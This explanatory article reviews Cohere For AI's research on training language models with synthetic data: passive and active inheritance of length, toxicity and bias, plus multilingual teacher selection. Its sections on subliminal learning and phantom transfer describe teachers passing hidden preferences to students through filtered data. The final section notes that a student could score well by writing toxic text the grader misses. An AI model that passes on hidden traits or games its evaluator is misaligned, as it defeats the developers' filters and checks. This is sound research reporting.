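# Cohere For AI's Synthetic Data Research: Active Inheritance and Multilingual Arbitrage

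## Training one language model on another's output

For language models, synthetic data is training text written by a model instead of a person. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Toronto company Cohere, published two studies of how training on this text changes a model. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, measured which traits shift when a model trains on unselected answers from another model, and then selected answers to increase or decrease a particular trait. Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, drew answers from several models because no single model was best in every language.

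The lab grew out of "for.ai", a research collaboration that a group of friends and engineers started in 2017. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. The collaboration came back as Cohere For AI in June 2022 and was renamed Cohere Labs in April 2025, according to Cohere Labs. Sara Hooker, who led the lab, co-wrote both studies. Marzieh Fadaee, a co-author of *LLM See, LLM Do*, has since taken over from Hooker, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*.

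Shimabucoro and colleagues released their study of active inheritance as a preprint on 5 July 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The August 2024 preprint of *Multilingual Arbitrage* covers 70,000 training prompts in seven languages. The version for the ACL conference in July 2025, retitled *Multilingual Arbitration* (Odumakinde, D’souza and colleagues, 2025), adds a larger experiment with 1,358,000 prompts in 23 languages. Both studies use models from 2023 and 2024, such as Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Google's Gemma 2. Newer models have superseded these, so the results are evidence about a mechanism and not about current models.

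### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. It begins with a list of prompts. Shimabucoro and colleagues mostly used the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public collection of general English instructions. The teacher answers every prompt, in their case with at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each prompt and its answer then form a training pair, and an optimiser adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's answers become more probable. Shimabucoro and colleagues write the goal as

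$$\arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y})\sim \hat{D}}\left[\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's answer to it, $\hat{D}$ is the set of these pairs, and $\theta$ is the student's parameters. $p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the probability that the student would produce exactly that answer to that prompt. The goal is to find the parameters that make the teacher's answers as likely as possible on average.

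A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}_t\mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})$$

The student copies more than the developer may want because every token of the answer contributes a term to the sum, and the formula doesn't distinguish the tokens that were the reason for choosing this teacher. Suppose the developer chose it for its accuracy. Asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher compliments the question, names Canberra and adds two sentences about tourism. Training raises the probability of "Canberra", but also of several dozen other words that reflect the teacher's way of writing. Shimabucoro and colleagues call the objective "agnostic" on this point, since it rewards imitation whatever the answers contain.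 They call the resulting changes in a student passive inheritance when nobody selected the answers for the traits in question. These changes do not always make the student more like its teacher.

The teacher does not have to be the better model. The preprint described teachers as stronger than their students, while the EMNLP version describes them as "often but not exclusively" stronger. The later wording fits the experiments better, because in some of them the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is the teacher for the much larger Mixtral. A model can also train on its own answers, which is called self-distillation.

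### Why developers use synthetic data

The most obvious reason to train one language model on another's output is the cost of paying people to write good answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues argue that this expense long led researchers to treat datasets as fixed. They could prune, reweight or reformat a dataset, but they could not easily give it a property it lacked. A developer can now use a model to generate a new dataset that suits the purpose.

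Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) give two other motives in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*: privacy prevents access to original medical records, and a smaller distilled student costs less to run than a large model. *It's All Training* (2026) also notes that web text contains little explicit reasoning and that some site owners now block the programs that collect it.

In that last work, a group around the company PleIAs generated almost 80 billion tokens of text from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and trained models on nothing else. To isolate the effect of the data, the group also trained two otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher than these two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the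 other two had an extra round of training in following instructions and answer formats. It scored lower than a publicly released model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, which the group attributes to its narrow set of source articles.

### Model collapse

Two concerns motivate the Cohere studies. One is model collapse, a decline that can build up when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a continuation for every 64-token block of the training set, fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the initial model produced garbled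 text that was still about church architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

Part of the explanation is sampling. If a phrase turns up once in a thousand draws on average, and each generation's dataset consists of a thousand draws, the phrase will be missing from about 37% of such datasets ($0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$). A model that learns only from a dataset without the phrase cannot recover it. Sampling repeats in every generation, so rare content disappears first and variety shrinks. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor degradation.

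Whether this threatens real systems depends heavily on the set-up and on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two research groups looked at the same curve, on which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group concluded that collapse had occurred because it counted any increase in error, while the other concluded that it had not because it counted only unlimited growth. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that error grows without bound if each generation's output replaces all earlier data, but not if the outputs accumulate alongside the original data. They still expect some rare content to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much.

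Wu and colleagues extend the question to many models that learn from one another. They draw the models as points and the flow of training data as arrows. For linear regression and a wider family of statistical estimators, they prove that a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no path back to a stable source, meaning one that does not change from round to round. In their example, a model with one stable source and one unstable source collapses. A fixed teacher is a stable source, and they cite distillation as a case where training on wholly synthetic answers succeeds. The theorems do not directly cover large language models.

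Other papers are more pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that even a small share of synthetic data can set off a collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model whose error stops falling with more data is worse than it should be, but its error won't necessarily keep growing from one generation to the next. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also finds that the field has no general definition of collapse yet.

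The number of generations matters most for the Cohere studies. Xie and Hu distinguish collapse, which unfolds over many rounds, from the transfer of traits in a single round of distillation, and both Cohere studies compare students after a single round. Odumakinde and colleagues name collapse as a danger of relying on one teacher, but their experiments do not test whether several teachers would prevent it. The more modest concern that does apply to one round is that the student cannot learn from the teacher's answers anything those answers leave out.

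### Dependence on one teacher

The other worry is that most synthetic datasets come from one teacher, which passes on its weaknesses along with its strengths. This may be tolerable in English, but it is much less so across languages, because developers train most strong models mainly on a few languages with plentiful text. If a teacher writes stilted Ukrainian, a student trained on its output has no better Ukrainian to imitate.

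Odumakinde and colleagues describe a market of massively multilingual models, general models with some multilingual ability, and models for a single region, with no obvious way to tell which would be the best teacher for a given language. Developers' claims are a poor guide. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did not explicitly claim multilingual support, yet people used them in many languages more often than they used mT0 or BLOOMZ, which were designed to be multilingual. Errors can also compound, since synthetic text in a language with little data may become a large part of what later models learn from. Odumakinde and colleagues propose multilingual arbitrage, which uses the strongest teacher for each prompt.

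### Objectives without a gradient

Ordinary training needs a score that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so that the optimiser can calculate which small adjustment improves it. The log-likelihood above varies this way, but the length of an answer does not. A program counts the tokens after the model has produced the text. A tiny change in the parameters either leaves the text as it was or swaps one token for another, so there is no gradient for the optimiser to use. Researchers call such a target a non-differentiable objective. A toxicity rating from an outside service is another example.

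Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring the model's answers and updating the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Shimabucoro and colleagues object that this can be unstable and require a lot of computing resources. The common version also needs a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and a reference copy of the original model in memory, which helps discourage changes that raise the score without improving the answer. They acknowledge that recent work found much less instability when the reward comes from human feedback.

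Cohere For AI's approach, called active inheritance, changes the training data but not the training step. For each prompt, it keeps the candidate answer that scores best on the chosen trait. The score only has to rank finished texts, so it needs no gradient. The method also doesn't require access to the teacher's internal probabilities, so closed commercial models can be used as teachers.

### The measures

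Five measures recur in the results.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Mean length of a model's answers to 100 test prompts, with a cap of 512 tokens | Mixtral averaged 148 tokens before fine-tuning |
| MTLD (Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity) | How many words a text runs, on average, before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below a set threshold | Two answers about the first moon landing scored 27.6 and 56.2; the second has the more varied vocabulary |
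| Expected Maximum Toxicity | The most toxic score among 25 sampled answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts | Worst answers of 90 and 50 on two prompts give 70 |
| Stereotype score | How often a model favours the stereotyped version of a sentence, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral | A score of 66 means about two sentences in three |
| Win rate | The share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer | 110 wins in 200 comparisons give 55% |

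The 300 prompts in the toxicity test are themselves highly toxic, chosen to provoke the model, and only the worst of 25 attempts at each prompt counts. A score of 70 is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversation. Social bias is also measured with BBQ, a question-answering test scored from −100 to 100, where 0 is neutral.

Another language model usually judges the answers used to calculate a win rate, because human raters are slow and costly. Odumakinde and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare answers to 200 held-out prompts in each language. They chose the training answers with a different model, a Cohere reward model, because a model used for both tasks would tend to favour its own selections.

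Model judges are known to favor long answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested four fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral as judges, which chose the longer of two answers in 52% to 72% of pairs. These rates are safer to use than the changes reported alongside them, which imply a starting rate for Llama-2-7B of 55.2% in one row and 61.0% in another. Some of the excess over 50% may be legitimate, because the longer answer is sometimes better. The figures do not measure GPT-4's preference for length, but the problem is general enough that the makers of AlpacaEval, a widely used test with a model as judge, released a length-controlled version in 2024. Without such a correction, a student model can win more comparisons just by learning to write longer answers.

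## Passive inheritance: what a student picks up from unselected data

### Six pairings of student and teacher

To measure passive inheritance, Shimabucoro and colleagues collected answers to the 52,000 Alpaca prompts from two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral. They then trained three students, Llama-2-7B, Mixtral and Llama-2-13B, on each set of answers. Two of the six teacher-student pairings are self-distillation. The prompts were not designed to bring out any particular trait.

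Each student made one pass over its 52,000 examples with QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A weight matrix $W_0$ in the original model becomes

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only $B$, which has $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows. Here $r$ is the rank of the adapter, and $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. Shimabucoro and colleagues used a rank of 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a typical size in Llama-2-7B, the adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers, 3% of the matrix's 16.8 million. QLoRA (quantised LoRA) also stores the fixed parameters at 4 bits each to save memory. This compression can itself change a model's behaviour, so the comparisons use the compressed original model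 as the baseline.

The team tracked more than 26 measures of textual style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Their tables contain no calibration results. They also ran seven standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. The table shows three of the main measures before and after training.

| Student | Teacher | Average on seven tests | Mean length in tokens | Expected Maximum Toxicity |
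|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | itself | 60.0 → 61.1 | 197 → 191 | 71.7 → 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixtral | 60.0 → 61.6 | 197 → 330 | 71.7 → 77.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | 62.9 → 62.1 | 199 → 257 | 64.2 → 79.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Mixtral | 62.9 → 63.5 | 199 → 285 | 64.2 → 80.5 |
| Mixtral | Llama-2-7B | 70.2 → 65.6 | 148 → 346 | 65.2 → 86.5 |
| Mixtral | itself | 70.2 → 69.3 | 148 → 134 | 65.2 → 71.1 |

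### Changes in ability, style and social bias

The Llama 2 students' average test scores changed by less than two points, but an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Llama-2-13B, trained on Llama-2-7B's answers, gained 9 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and lost about 5 points on each of two science tests. Mixtral's average fell further, by 4.6 points, when it learned from Llama-2-7B, and its score on the harder science test fell by almost 12. A developer who trained a strong student on a weak teacher's answers would have noticed this loss on a standard benchmark.

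All four students trained on another model's answers wrote longer responses after training. Shimabucoro and colleagues write that length more than doubled in two pairings, but their figures support this for only one, Mixtral trained on Llama-2-7B's answers (up 134%). Length rose 68% for Llama-2-7B trained on Mixtral's answers. The two students trained on their own answers wrote slightly less than before, though the drops are small enough to be chance. One of them, Mixtral, had the largest rise in vocabulary variety of any student, 16% on the MTLD scale.

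Social bias rose in some cases and fell in others, sometimes within one student. BBQ includes questions whose text does not contain the answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. When Llama-2-13B trained on Llama-2-7B's answers, its BBQ bias score for disability rose 80%, from 7.71 to 13.88. Its scores for age, gender, race, religion and nationality fell, with age dropping from 29.13 to 21.96.

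Percentages can exaggerate such changes when the starting score is close to zero. The same student's race score fell by 78%, but only from 1.16 to 0.26 on a 200-point scale. The disability change is more substantial, at 6 points. However, it is one of 36 BBQ changes (six categories for each of six pairings), and the largest of 36 changes will be fairly large even if most of the movement is noise.

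The length and toxicity results are more reliable. Mixtral's toxicity score rose by 21.3 points after it trained on Llama-2-7B's answers. If the published spread of 23.3 points is a standard deviation across the 300 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 points. That error covers variation from the choice of test prompts but not random variation between training runs, since the tables give a single result for each pairing.

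### Whether "inheritance" is the right word

A student trained on its teacher's unselected data can become more toxic than the teacher, so "inheritance" does not always mean that the student becomes more like its teacher. Before training, Mixtral's Expected Maximum Toxicity was 65.2, and that of its teacher, Llama-2-7B, was 71.7. After training, Mixtral's score was 86.5. The share of prompts on which at least one of its 25 answers was toxic rose from 70% to 99%, compared with 80% for the teacher.

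The same happened with length. Mixtral averaged 148 tokens before training and 346 after, well above its teacher's average of 197.

Four of the six pairings involve two different models. In those four, neither the length nor the toxicity of the student's answers ended up between the student's starting value and the teacher's. In some cases the student moved away from the teacher. Mixtral wrote shorter and less toxic answers than Llama-2-7B, but Llama-2-7B's answers became longer and more toxic after it trained on Mixtral's.

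The results for social bias are more mixed. Mixtral's six BBQ scores sum to 68.3 and Llama-2-7B's to 41.5. After training on Llama-2-7B's answers, Mixtral's total fell to 43.6, almost exactly its teacher's level, as the word "inheritance" would suggest. In the reverse pairing, Llama-2-7B's total also fell, to 35.5, even though its teacher was the more biased model. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that students do not strictly move towards their teachers, so "passive inheritance" does not imply that a student comes to resemble its teacher.

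The length result is harder to interpret because the tables do not give the average length of the answers the students trained on. Those answers were to the Alpaca prompts, whereas the teachers' averages come from 100 test prompts. Llama-2-7B may have written much longer answers to the Alpaca prompts than to the test prompts, in which case Mixtral may have closely matched the length of its training data. A fault in the training format that kept students from learning when to end an answer could also have produced long outputs, but the self-distilled students presumably used the same format, and their outputs did not get longer.

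### Toxicity and the erosion of safety training

Five of the six students became more toxic, and most of those five ended up well above their teachers, so the teachers' own toxicity can't fully explain the increase. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on useful, harmless-looking data such as Alpaca can make a model more harmful. The suggested explanation is forgetting, in which later training on something else partly undoes a chat model's training to avoid harmful answers. On this account, even data with nothing toxic in it can make a model more toxic if it changes the parameters in a way that weakens the earlier training.

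The explanation fits the overshoot, but the experiment does not test it directly because it does not include a student trained on human-written answers to the same 52,000 prompts. If that student became just as toxic, the cause would be fine-tuning in general; otherwise, it would be something about model-written answers.

Self-distillation is a partial substitute, because it uses the same prompts and training procedure without a second model. Mixtral's toxicity score rose by 5.9 points when it trained on its own answers and by 21.3 when it trained on Llama-2-7B's. Llama-2-7B's score fell by 7.3 points with its own answers and rose by 5.5 with Mixtral's. So the source of the answers matters, even though the student's score doesn't approach the teacher's.

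The comparison probably understates the effect of fine-tuning alone. A model already assigns a high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes its parameters little. Human-written answers, like another model's, would be unfamiliar to the student and could disturb its earlier safety training just as much.

Evidence from outside the Cohere experiment suggests that fine-tuning on text written by people can raise toxicity too. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) covers several chat models fine-tuned with LoRA on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The share of toxic outputs rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in every model family except Llama-2-7B, where it fell by 0.1 points. On the most provocative prompts, the share for Google's small Gemma-2B model rose by 13.1 points. The prompts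 and measures differ from Cohere's, so these figures cannot show how much of Mixtral's 21-point increase would have occurred without a teacher model.

### Students as judges

Shimabucoro and colleagues also tested whether training on a teacher's answers changes which answers a student prefers when it acts as a judge. They used six models, which were the original Llama-2-7B and Mixtral and four students made by training each of those two on its own answers and on the other's. Each model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, for a total of 4,830 answers. The judges compared the six answers to each prompt in all possible pairs. The researchers measured how often each judge agreed with people on a separate set of about 2,500 human annotations, four for each of 650 instructions.

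The students' preferences moved towards their teachers'. The largest change was in Llama-2-7B, whose agreement with Mixtral rose by 13.2% after it trained on Mixtral's answers. This is closer to inheritance in the ordinary sense than the toxicity results are. It is also somewhat surprising, because the students trained on answers to general instructions and not on examples of judging.

Agreement with people depended on the teacher:

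| Judge | Trained on answers from | Agreement with people | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | itself | 50.4% | −1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixtral | 56.5% | +4.6 |
| Mixtral | Llama-2-7B | 57.4% | −9.9 |
| Mixtral | itself | 68.1% | +0.8 |

A judge that picks between two answers at random should agree with people about half the time. Llama-2-7B started at 51.9% agreement, so it had almost no useful judgement to lose or pass on. Mixtral started at 67.3% and lost more than half of its lead over chance by training on Llama-2-7B's answers.

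The students' preferences when judging answers also shifted. Mixtral picked answers from the Llama 2 family 4.4 points more often after training on Llama-2-7B's answers, which Shimabucoro and colleagues read as a bias towards the teacher's whole family. Lower reliability could explain at least part of this shift. Before training, Mixtral had picked its own family's answers in about 59% of cases, and a judge that becomes less reliable will drift towards 50% whichever family its teacher belongs to. Llama-2-7B's shift towards Mixtral's family is also ambiguous, because a judge that had become better at recognising good answers would probably choose Mixtral's more often.

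In all these comparisons, the student's original model mattered more than the data. The self-distilled judges still agreed with their original versions more than 80% of the time, and a student trained on the other model's answers remained closer to its own starting point than to the teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues expect that replacing a model's preferences with another's would take more data and longer training.

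### Subliminal learning

The Cohere experiment studied traits that a program can score in a text. A year later, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data in which it is not visible, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard version of the experiment. The researcher gives the teacher a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and asks it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. A student built from the same base model as the teacher then trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

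The student could not have picked up the preference for owls by imitating anything a reader would recognise in the data. One proposed explanation is that the hidden instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Because the student has nearly the same parameters as the teacher, the easiest way for it to reproduce those tendencies may be to change internally as the instruction changed the teacher, which would also give it the preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this idea, treating the instruction as a direction in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, which the student learns from the numbers.

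Most of Cohere's results don't involve a teacher and student with the same base model. Cloud and colleagues reported that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer without one. Llama-2-7B and Mixtral are different models, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for what happened when one trained on the other's answers. Subliminal learning is also harder to filter out. A developer can measure the length or toxicity of training answers and reject the ones that score badly, but a list of numbers contains no recognizable sign of the trait being passed on.

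Phantom transfer, a variant that Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, lies between the two. The teacher has a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary Alpaca instructions, the same kind of data that Cohere used. A language model that knows the target removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference. The preference still reaches students, including those with a different base model. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigations found faint traces in the remaining text that people and models could often identify, so the transfer may owe more to imperfect filtering than to truly hidden signals.

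### The dispute over LoRA

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether subliminal learning is a general property of training or a side effect of LoRA, the method underlying Cohere's QLoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists using adapters of different ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

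Feng and colleagues attribute the inverted U to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, when low-rank adapters need larger steps. With a suitable rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. The amount of data also mattered. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks.

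Two other results suggest that LoRA is not necessary. Morgulis and Hewitt found in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that full fine-tuning passes on a trait when the researcher adds a steering vector to the teacher instead of instructing it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model did. LoRA still makes the effect much easier to obtain with a modest amount of data. The choice of layers also matters. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), high-rank adapters transferred animal preferences better when they covered only the model's early layers. That paper leaves open how rank, layers, learning rate and data interact.

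Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the prompt, and this finding still holds after the correction. One student, a Qwen model from Alibaba trained with its standard opening instruction, named the wolf in 50% of its answers when that instruction was present and 13% when it was absent. The rate before training was 9%.

These results suggest that, under other training settings, the same Alpaca answers might change the length or toxicity of a student's responses by a different amount than Cohere measured. Shimabucoro and colleagues used one adapter rank and one pass over the data, and did not compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning. However, nobody has shown that visible traits such as length and toxicity respond to rank and data size as hidden preferences do.

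Subliminal learning also resembles Cohere's experiment in that students do not simply copy their teachers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 possible preferences within a category such as colours or animals, and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. In 75% of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

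## Active inheritance: choosing training answers by a measured trait

Active inheritance trains the student only on the candidate answer that scores best on a chosen trait. In symbols, the answer that enters the training set is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}(x)} f(x,y')$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of $k$ candidates for the prompt $x$, and $f$ maps a prompt and an answer to a score, such as the answer's token count. To reduce a trait such as toxicity, the developer keeps the candidate with the lowest score instead.

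In this invented example, three models explain why a neighbour's dog barks at night:

| Candidate | Length in tokens | MTLD | Toxicity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and rude | 60 | 82 | 35 |
| B: long and repetitive | 210 | 48 | 3 |
| C: medium length and polite | 120 | 61 | 1 |

A developer who wants longer answers keeps B, and one who wants less toxic answers keeps C. One who wants a more varied vocabulary keeps A even though it is rude, because the choice depends only on what $f$ measures. The rule also can't supply a trait that no candidate has, so if all three answers were toxic, the student would train on the least toxic one.

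### Earlier methods of the same kind

Before 2024, researchers already knew the selection rule as best-of-k or rejection sampling, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had built a training method on it in *RAFT*. In this method, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the first model trains on the highest-scoring answers. The improved model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising.

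Shimabucoro and colleagues say their method differs from earlier ones in two ways. It scores answers with an explicit measure, so a developer does not have to train a large reward model. It also allows candidate answers from any model, including closed ones, whereas they describe earlier methods as restricted to a single teacher that stays close to the student.

Neither difference is as clear-cut as this suggests. Dong and colleagues mention RRHF, a method from the same year that already drew its candidates from a range of sources. And the toxicity score in Cohere's experiment comes from Perspective API, a trained classifier that differs from a reward model mainly in that someone else trained it.

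The closest predecessor is probably *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022). Wang, Ping and colleagues used a language model to generate 100,000 documents, kept the half that Perspective API rated least toxic, and fine-tuned the same model on them. Cohere's contribution was to apply one rule to several traits and to draw on several unrelated teachers.

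Legal terms can also restrict the use of closed teachers. One of the teachers was Cohere's own Command-R+, and Cohere's terms of use forbid training other models on its output. Shimabucoro and colleagues note in the preprint that they received special permission.

### Candidates and a random baseline

For the length and vocabulary experiments, the team again used the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. In the multi-source version, five teachers each wrote one answer to every prompt: Llama-2-7B, Mixtral, Google's Gemma-7B, and Cohere's Aya-8B and Command-R+. The team discarded four-fifths of these 260,000 answers. In the single-source version, Llama-2-7B wrote ten answers to each prompt. The students were Llama-2-7B and Mixtral, so single-source training of Llama-2-7B is a form of self-distillation.

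The toxicity experiment used prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings from web pages, because they sometimes draw out toxic text. About 11,000 of the training prompts scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1, and 40,000 scored lower. The team kept toxic prompts to about a fifth of the total to avoid harming the students' general abilities. The same teachers completed the sentences, Perspective API scored every completion, and the students trained on the least toxic one for each prompt. The test used 300 other prompts from the collection, all scoring at least 0.8.

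For comparison, the team also trained students on a candidate picked at random for each prompt. This baseline is essential because passive inheritance can change a student's traits even when no one selects for them. In toxicity research, for example, *UniDetox* (2025) reports that ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, made other models less toxic.

### How much selection adds

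Shimabucoro and colleagues report increases of up to 116% in length and 43% in lexical diversity, and a reduction of up to 40% in toxicity. All three figures compare the final student with the original model, so they combine the effect of selection with the effect of training on any of the candidates. Comparing the final student with the random baseline separates the two effects.

| Trait | Teachers | Student | Original → random → selected | Change with random choice | Further change with selection |
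|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One | Llama-2-7B | 196 → 184 → 211 | −12 | +27 |
| Length | One | Mixtral | 148 → 290 → 313 | +142 | +23 |
| Length | Five | Llama-2-7B | 196 → 344 → 326 | +148 | −18 |
| Length | Five | Mixtral | 148 → 303 → 321 | +155 | +18 |
| MTLD | One | Llama-2-7B | 56.4 → 63.1 → 72.9 | +6.7 | +9.8 |
| MTLD | One | Mixtral | 55.5 → 67.7 → 79.4 | +12.2 | +11.7 |
| MTLD | Five | Llama-2-7B | 56.4 → 53.8 → 60.9 | −2.6 | +7.1 |
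| MTLD | Five | Mixtral | 55.5 → 55.9 → 64.2 | +0.4 | +8.3 |
| Toxicity | One | Llama-2-7B | 71.7 → 68.1 → 50.7 | −3.6 | −17.4 |
| Toxicity | One | Mixtral | 65.2 → 70.3 → 43.2 | +5.1 | −27.1 |
| Toxicity | Five | Llama-2-7B | 71.7 → 70.5 → 42.7 | −1.2 | −27.8 |
| Toxicity | Five | Mixtral | 65.2 → 72.6 → 42.5 | +7.4 | −30.1 |

Little of the 116% gain in length came from selection. The figure is for Mixtral with five teachers, where the student's answers grew by 173 tokens. Choosing training answers at random added 155 tokens, and selecting the longest ones added another 18. With Llama-2-7B and five teachers, selecting the longest answers produced a student that gave shorter answers than one trained on random picks.

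About half of the 43% gain in diversity comes from selection. Training Mixtral on random answers from Llama-2-7B raised its score on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, by 12.2 points. Training it on the most varied answers instead added another 11.7.

Selection accounts for nearly all of the 40% fall in Llama-2-7B's toxicity with five teachers. Choosing completions at random lowered the model's score by 1.2 points, and selection lowered it by a further 27.8. Random completions made Mixtral more toxic, so selection had to offset that increase as well.

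The length effects are small enough to be noise. The team measured length on only 100 test prompts, and answer lengths in comparable students have a standard deviation of about 100 tokens, so each average has a standard error of about 10 tokens. A difference of 18 tokens between two students is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

Variation between training runs may be a larger problem. The published results include two Mixtral students trained on unselected Llama-2-7B answers to the Alpaca prompts, one from the passive inheritance experiment and one used as a random baseline. The first student's answers averaged 346 tokens with an MTLD score of 56.2, and the second's averaged 290 tokens with a score of 67.7. The difference in MTLD is about as large as the effect of selection on Mixtral's diversity, and the difference in length is more than twice the effect of selection on length.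 Different sampling settings or chance could explain these differences. The corresponding pair of Llama-2-7B students differs much less.

The evidence that selection increases diversity is still reasonably good, because diversity rose by similar amounts in all four settings. Selection succeeded most clearly on toxicity, where its smallest effect was 17 points on a test of 300 prompts.

### Larger pools of candidates

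With more candidates to choose from, the selected answer should score better. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 5 independent candidates would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 25 about 2.0. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by taking one, two or five answers from each of the five teachers.

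| Candidates per prompt | Gain in MTLD | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0% | 66.3% |
| 10 | 33.9% | 61.2% |
| 25 | 42.0% | 47.4% |

Diversity improved as expected with more candidates, mostly between 5 and 10. The training answers selected for length presumably grew too, since the longest of 25 answers is usually longer than the longest of 5, but the student's own answers shrank from about 326 tokens to 289.

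Another of the team's experiments fits this odd result. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on each teacher's Alpaca answers and found no clear relationship between the lengths of a teacher's answers and those of its student. If students don't reliably copy the length of their training answers, choosing longer ones is a poor way to control how much a student writes. Asking for longer answers in the prompt might work better, though the experiment didn't test this.

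Pool size also affects the comparison between one teacher and five. With ten candidates per prompt, Llama-2-7B's diversity rose by 29% with one teacher and 34% with five. The gain with five teachers was only 8% when they supplied five candidates per prompt in total.

### Perspective API as both selector and judge

The toxicity result depends on one tool, Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its scores were used both to select the training answers and to evaluate the trained student models. A student could therefore score well by producing toxic text that the tool fails to detect, instead of becoming less toxic.

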